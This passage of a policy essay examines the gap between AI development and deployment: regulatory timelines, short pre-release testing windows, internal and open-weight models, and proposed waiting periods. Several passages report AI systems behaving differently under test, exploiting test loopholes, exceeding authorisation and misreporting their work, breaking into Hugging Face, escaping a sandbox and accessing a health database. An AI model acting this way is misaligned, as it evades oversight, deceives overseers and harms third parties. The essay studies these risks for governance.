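| EU, general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems, original date | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems, current date | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months |
| EU, high-risk AI in products, current date | August 2024 | August 2028 | 48 months |
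| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | about 12 months |
| Illinois audits | July 2026 | 2028 | at least 17 months |

The state laws are faster partly because they require less. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires anyone to show that a hiring tool or a credit model works. Kwon and Casper also point out that neither provides for independent verification of what companies report. The Illinois audits could provide some of this verification, but not before 2028.

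The EU's timetable follows a similar pattern. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one later, yet its duties began 28 months before those for stand-alone high-risk systems are due to begin. A rule for a few large developers is probably much easier to put into practice than one for every employer and bank that uses AI.

Many uses of AI, such as note-taking assistants and reference chatbots for doctors, have spread faster than the EU's high-risk duties have taken effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. The comparison fits the high-risk duties fairly well, but California brought a signed law into force in three months.

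### How much time developers spend on testing

Developers work on a much shorter timescale. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving safety testers days with new models, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarized in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as one of these models. Both articles rely on the same report, so they don't confirm each other.

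Outside testers also get little time, usually days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most outside testers can only send the model questions and read its answers, not examine its internal workings. With more time, they could design tests for the particular model, fix mistakes in those tests and run them again. But longer testing takes more of the developer's staff time and can delay the release.

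A week may be enough to measure some capabilities, since a computer can put thousands of benchmark questions to a model in an afternoon. It is far too short to find out how patients or lawyers will use the answers. Medical trials of AI in use have taken from about six months to almost five years.

Extra days of testing may not help if the model recognizes a test and behaves differently. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

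Tests can still change a company's plans. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). These would be serious faults in a hospital or a bank, where staff would have to check both the work and the model's account of it.

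OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the failed tests seem to have delayed this line of models by a month or two. A delay of that length matters to a company in a close race, but it is much shorter than the time the EU needed to publish a single technical standard for high-risk AI.

### Whether anyone uses the time

The AI Act lets companies show compliance by following harmonized standards, which are technical specifications that the EU recognizes. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request. The others are still in development, according to the European Parliament's timeline. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't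 asked for standards on general-purpose models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice for those.

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU wasted the chance to fix its law. Raposo describes most of the amendment's changes as cosmetic and says the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of companies with high-risk systems. Someone who supports those demands could still share the concern that the EU only gained time, because the 16 extra months are useful only if the standards bodies finish their work.

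Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, with deeper access than most outsiders get. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party access is still at the developer's discretion. A company in a hurry can therefore shorten the testing period or skip outside testing, unless a law prevents it.

Long delays in medicine haven't led to much testing on patients either. Researchers could link very few FDA-authorized AI devices to a registered prospective trial. Much of the deployment gap is spent negotiating contracts, training staff and waiting for insurers, none of which shows whether a system is safe. A hospital can spend three years buying a product without learning much about its errors.

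### Harm that comes before adoption

A long gap would help with many kinds of harm, even if nobody planned for it. A faulty diagnostic program can't misdiagnose anyone until a clinic uses it. But some of the most serious harms from general-purpose models don't depend on adoption by hospitals, courts or banks.

Developers can use their newest models before anyone else. Kwon and Casper explain that internal models often have fewer safeguards than the ones customers get, and may include "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Internal models may also have access to the company's code and permission to start training runs. An employee could misuse such a model, or it could damage the systems it works on. Jain said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for shipping a model to users, which suggests that a model can fail the release standard and still be used inside the company.

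In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two developments that underscored growing risks: the break-in, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Geo News also mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed the database of Australia's health system, an incident that did not depend on whether Australian hospitals were using AI.

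Laws cover internal use unevenly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both address it, but Kwon and Casper say both laws leave important terms, such as "extensively", undefined. The AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those built solely for scientific research. It also requires detailed reports on a model only when the model goes on the market. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could be enforced only once a company releases a system. By contrast, US inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies must show the FDA their plans before testing on people.

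It is hard to say how large this problem is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, acknowledges that outsiders know very little about how developers use their own models. Outsiders also can't report faults in a model they have never seen, as customers and independent researchers often do with public models.

Misuse can also begin before institutions adopt AI, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs no procurement process, training program or board approval. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of real attackers using AI. They also report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards are only useful while the developer controls the model.

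Open-weight models take away that control. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model, change it and often remove its safeguards. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Epoch AI (2026) reported a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

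If a new closed model turned out to be dangerously good at hacking, Epoch AI's estimate implies that governments and software companies would have roughly half a year after its release before a downloadable model could do the same. Nobody can reliably recall a downloadable model once it is released. Half a year may be enough time to fix many of the weaknesses that the closed model can find. But of the laws in the table, only SB 53 would take effect within that time, even if legislators had passed them all on the day the closed model was released.

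### A wait before building the next model

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed creating a delay where none exists now. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that he had outlined a law for the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the law's five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of development. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

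Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As described, the limit wouldn't stop a bank or a hospital from using the model during the wait. It would give the company and its evaluators time to find problems before the model influenced its successors. Anthropic has promised a 14-day version as an experiment.

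Waiting to use a new model would delay overall progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. In a hypothetical example, a new model lets a laboratory do in two days what took three with the old one. During a 60-day wait, the laboratory still does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days. If this happens with six models in a row, the total delay is 120 days.

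*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. It also estimates that 14-day waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates come from the same group's modeling, and Lifland calls his numbers highly uncertain, so their rough agreement isn't strong evidence that either is right.

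These delays are much shorter than those Amodei has said would help. Gould and Bostock point out that in September, Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude will be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

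Even a sixty-day wait could be useful for testing, since it is several times what outside testers usually get today. Its value would depend on whether testers had good access and whether the company or the government would act on what they found.

### Correcting mistakes as AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about slow diffusion. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, so fast progress in the laboratory isn't dangerous in itself. If AI spreads slowly through consequential work, people can find and fix its faults along the way. They therefore recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience means being able to limit the damage from a failure and recover from it, even if nobody predicted it. One example is the automatic trading pauses that US regulators introduced after the 2010 Flash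 Crash.

Suppose a fault seriously harms one patient in 10,000, and investigators need six months after the first case to identify the cause. If clinics use the system on 1,000 patients a month, they will treat 6,000 more in that time, and the expected number harmed is 0.6. At 100,000 patients a month, it is 60. The slower diffusion therefore prevents 99% of the expected harm during the investigation.

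This works only if someone notices the first case. Traders saw the Flash Crash as it happened, but a missed diagnosis may never be noticed. Nobody can undo a mistaken air strike.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. It implies that early in the deployment gap, when rules are easiest to introduce, regulators have the least evidence about what those rules should require.

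Computer-aided mammography was already in widespread use, and Medicare was paying extra for it, by the time a large study cast doubt on the software.

Some failures appear only in use, however long the developer tests. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples. "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google's Gemini image generator failed embarrassingly on historical figures, seemingly because Google had never tested it on them. Both faults seem obvious in hindsight. Neither did much harm, but a similar oversight in a system that prescribes drugs could do much more.

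Slow diffusion can ease Collingridge's dilemma by producing evidence from a few users before many people depend on the system. A gap in which nobody uses the system produces no such evidence. Five years of gradual, closely monitored use therefore help regulators much more than five years of waiting followed by a sudden launch.

The break-ins of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They could answer that letting an agent act on a computer network is a kind of deployment, even during a test. That seems fair, but it means deployment can begin before release, when slow adoption by customers offers no protection.

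### What waiting costs

A delay also harms the people whom a working system would have helped. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for slower AI development, mentions that Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. The harm can be more ordinary too. Some people with diabetes lose sight that earlier screening could have saved, and some tenants lose cases because they can't afford a lawyer.

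Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to be faulty and how quickly anyone would notice. In an invented example, a new hospital system has an 80% chance of working and saving 100 lives a year, and a 20% chance of having a hidden fault that causes 300 deaths a year. A one-year trial would reveal whether it has the fault.

Waiting for the trial loses an expected 0.8 × 100 = 80 lives. If hospitals start at once and take two years to notice a fault, the expected loss is 0.2 × 300 × 2 = 120 lives, so the trial is the better choice. If they take six months, the expected loss is 30 lives, so starting at once is better. The two choices are equally good if noticing a fault takes 16 months.

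Good monitoring can therefore replace some testing before use. But hospitals can be slow to notice faults, as they were with Epic's sepsis predictor. A trial can also reduce the harm from waiting, because patients in its AI group get any benefit immediately.

Governments face the same choice with rules, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The EU has arguably made both mistakes with one law, writing its high-risk duties before chatbots were in wide use and then postponing them until long after. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about acting too early, because they think drastic measures designed to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

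### Which rules depend on the gap

Rules for AI can take effect when a model reaches a certain capability, when someone deploys it, or when it starts operating without a person checking its work.

| What triggers the rule | Examples | Does it need a long deployment gap? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | EU duties for general-purpose models; Amodei's waiting period | No | Tests may miss the capability |
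| Deployment | FDA device review; EU duties for high-risk systems | Only if the rule doesn't exist yet | Usually misses internal use |
| Degree of autonomy | Medicare's requirement that a physician do the final read of a scan; Utah's review of the first 250 renewals | No, but it needs time between first use and unchecked use | The human check may be a formality |

Capability rules can apply before a model has any customers, so they are best suited to internal use and cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but it concedes that AI's complexity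 makes equal rigor difficult. Capability rules also don't address whether a hospital has connected a harmless model to its records badly.

Whether regulators need a long gap depends largely on whether the deployment rule already exists. The FDA didn't need one to prepare for IDx-DR, because its requirement for permission was decades old and itself created part of the gap. The EU did need one for AI that screens job applicants, because it had to write the duties while employers were already buying the software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an approach closer to the FDA's for the riskiest general-purpose models. Regulators would eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorize a release, and could require more testing or safeguards first. That would turn the developer's week of outside testing into a wait that the developer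 couldn't shorten alone.

Regulators have the most time left to write rules for AI that acts with little human oversight. Lawyers, doctors and bank staff already use AI, so it is too late to write rules before first use. But very few UK financial firms have agents that act with little human involvement, and most hospital leaders still want people to validate AI's output. Regulators in these fields can probably still decide what evidence a company must show before it removes human oversight.

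A rule that requires a person to check an AI's output is useful only if the check works. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial often responded poorly to the AI's warnings, and military staff may have only minutes to review a target. A regulator could test reviewers by slipping known errors into the system's output and counting how many they catch.
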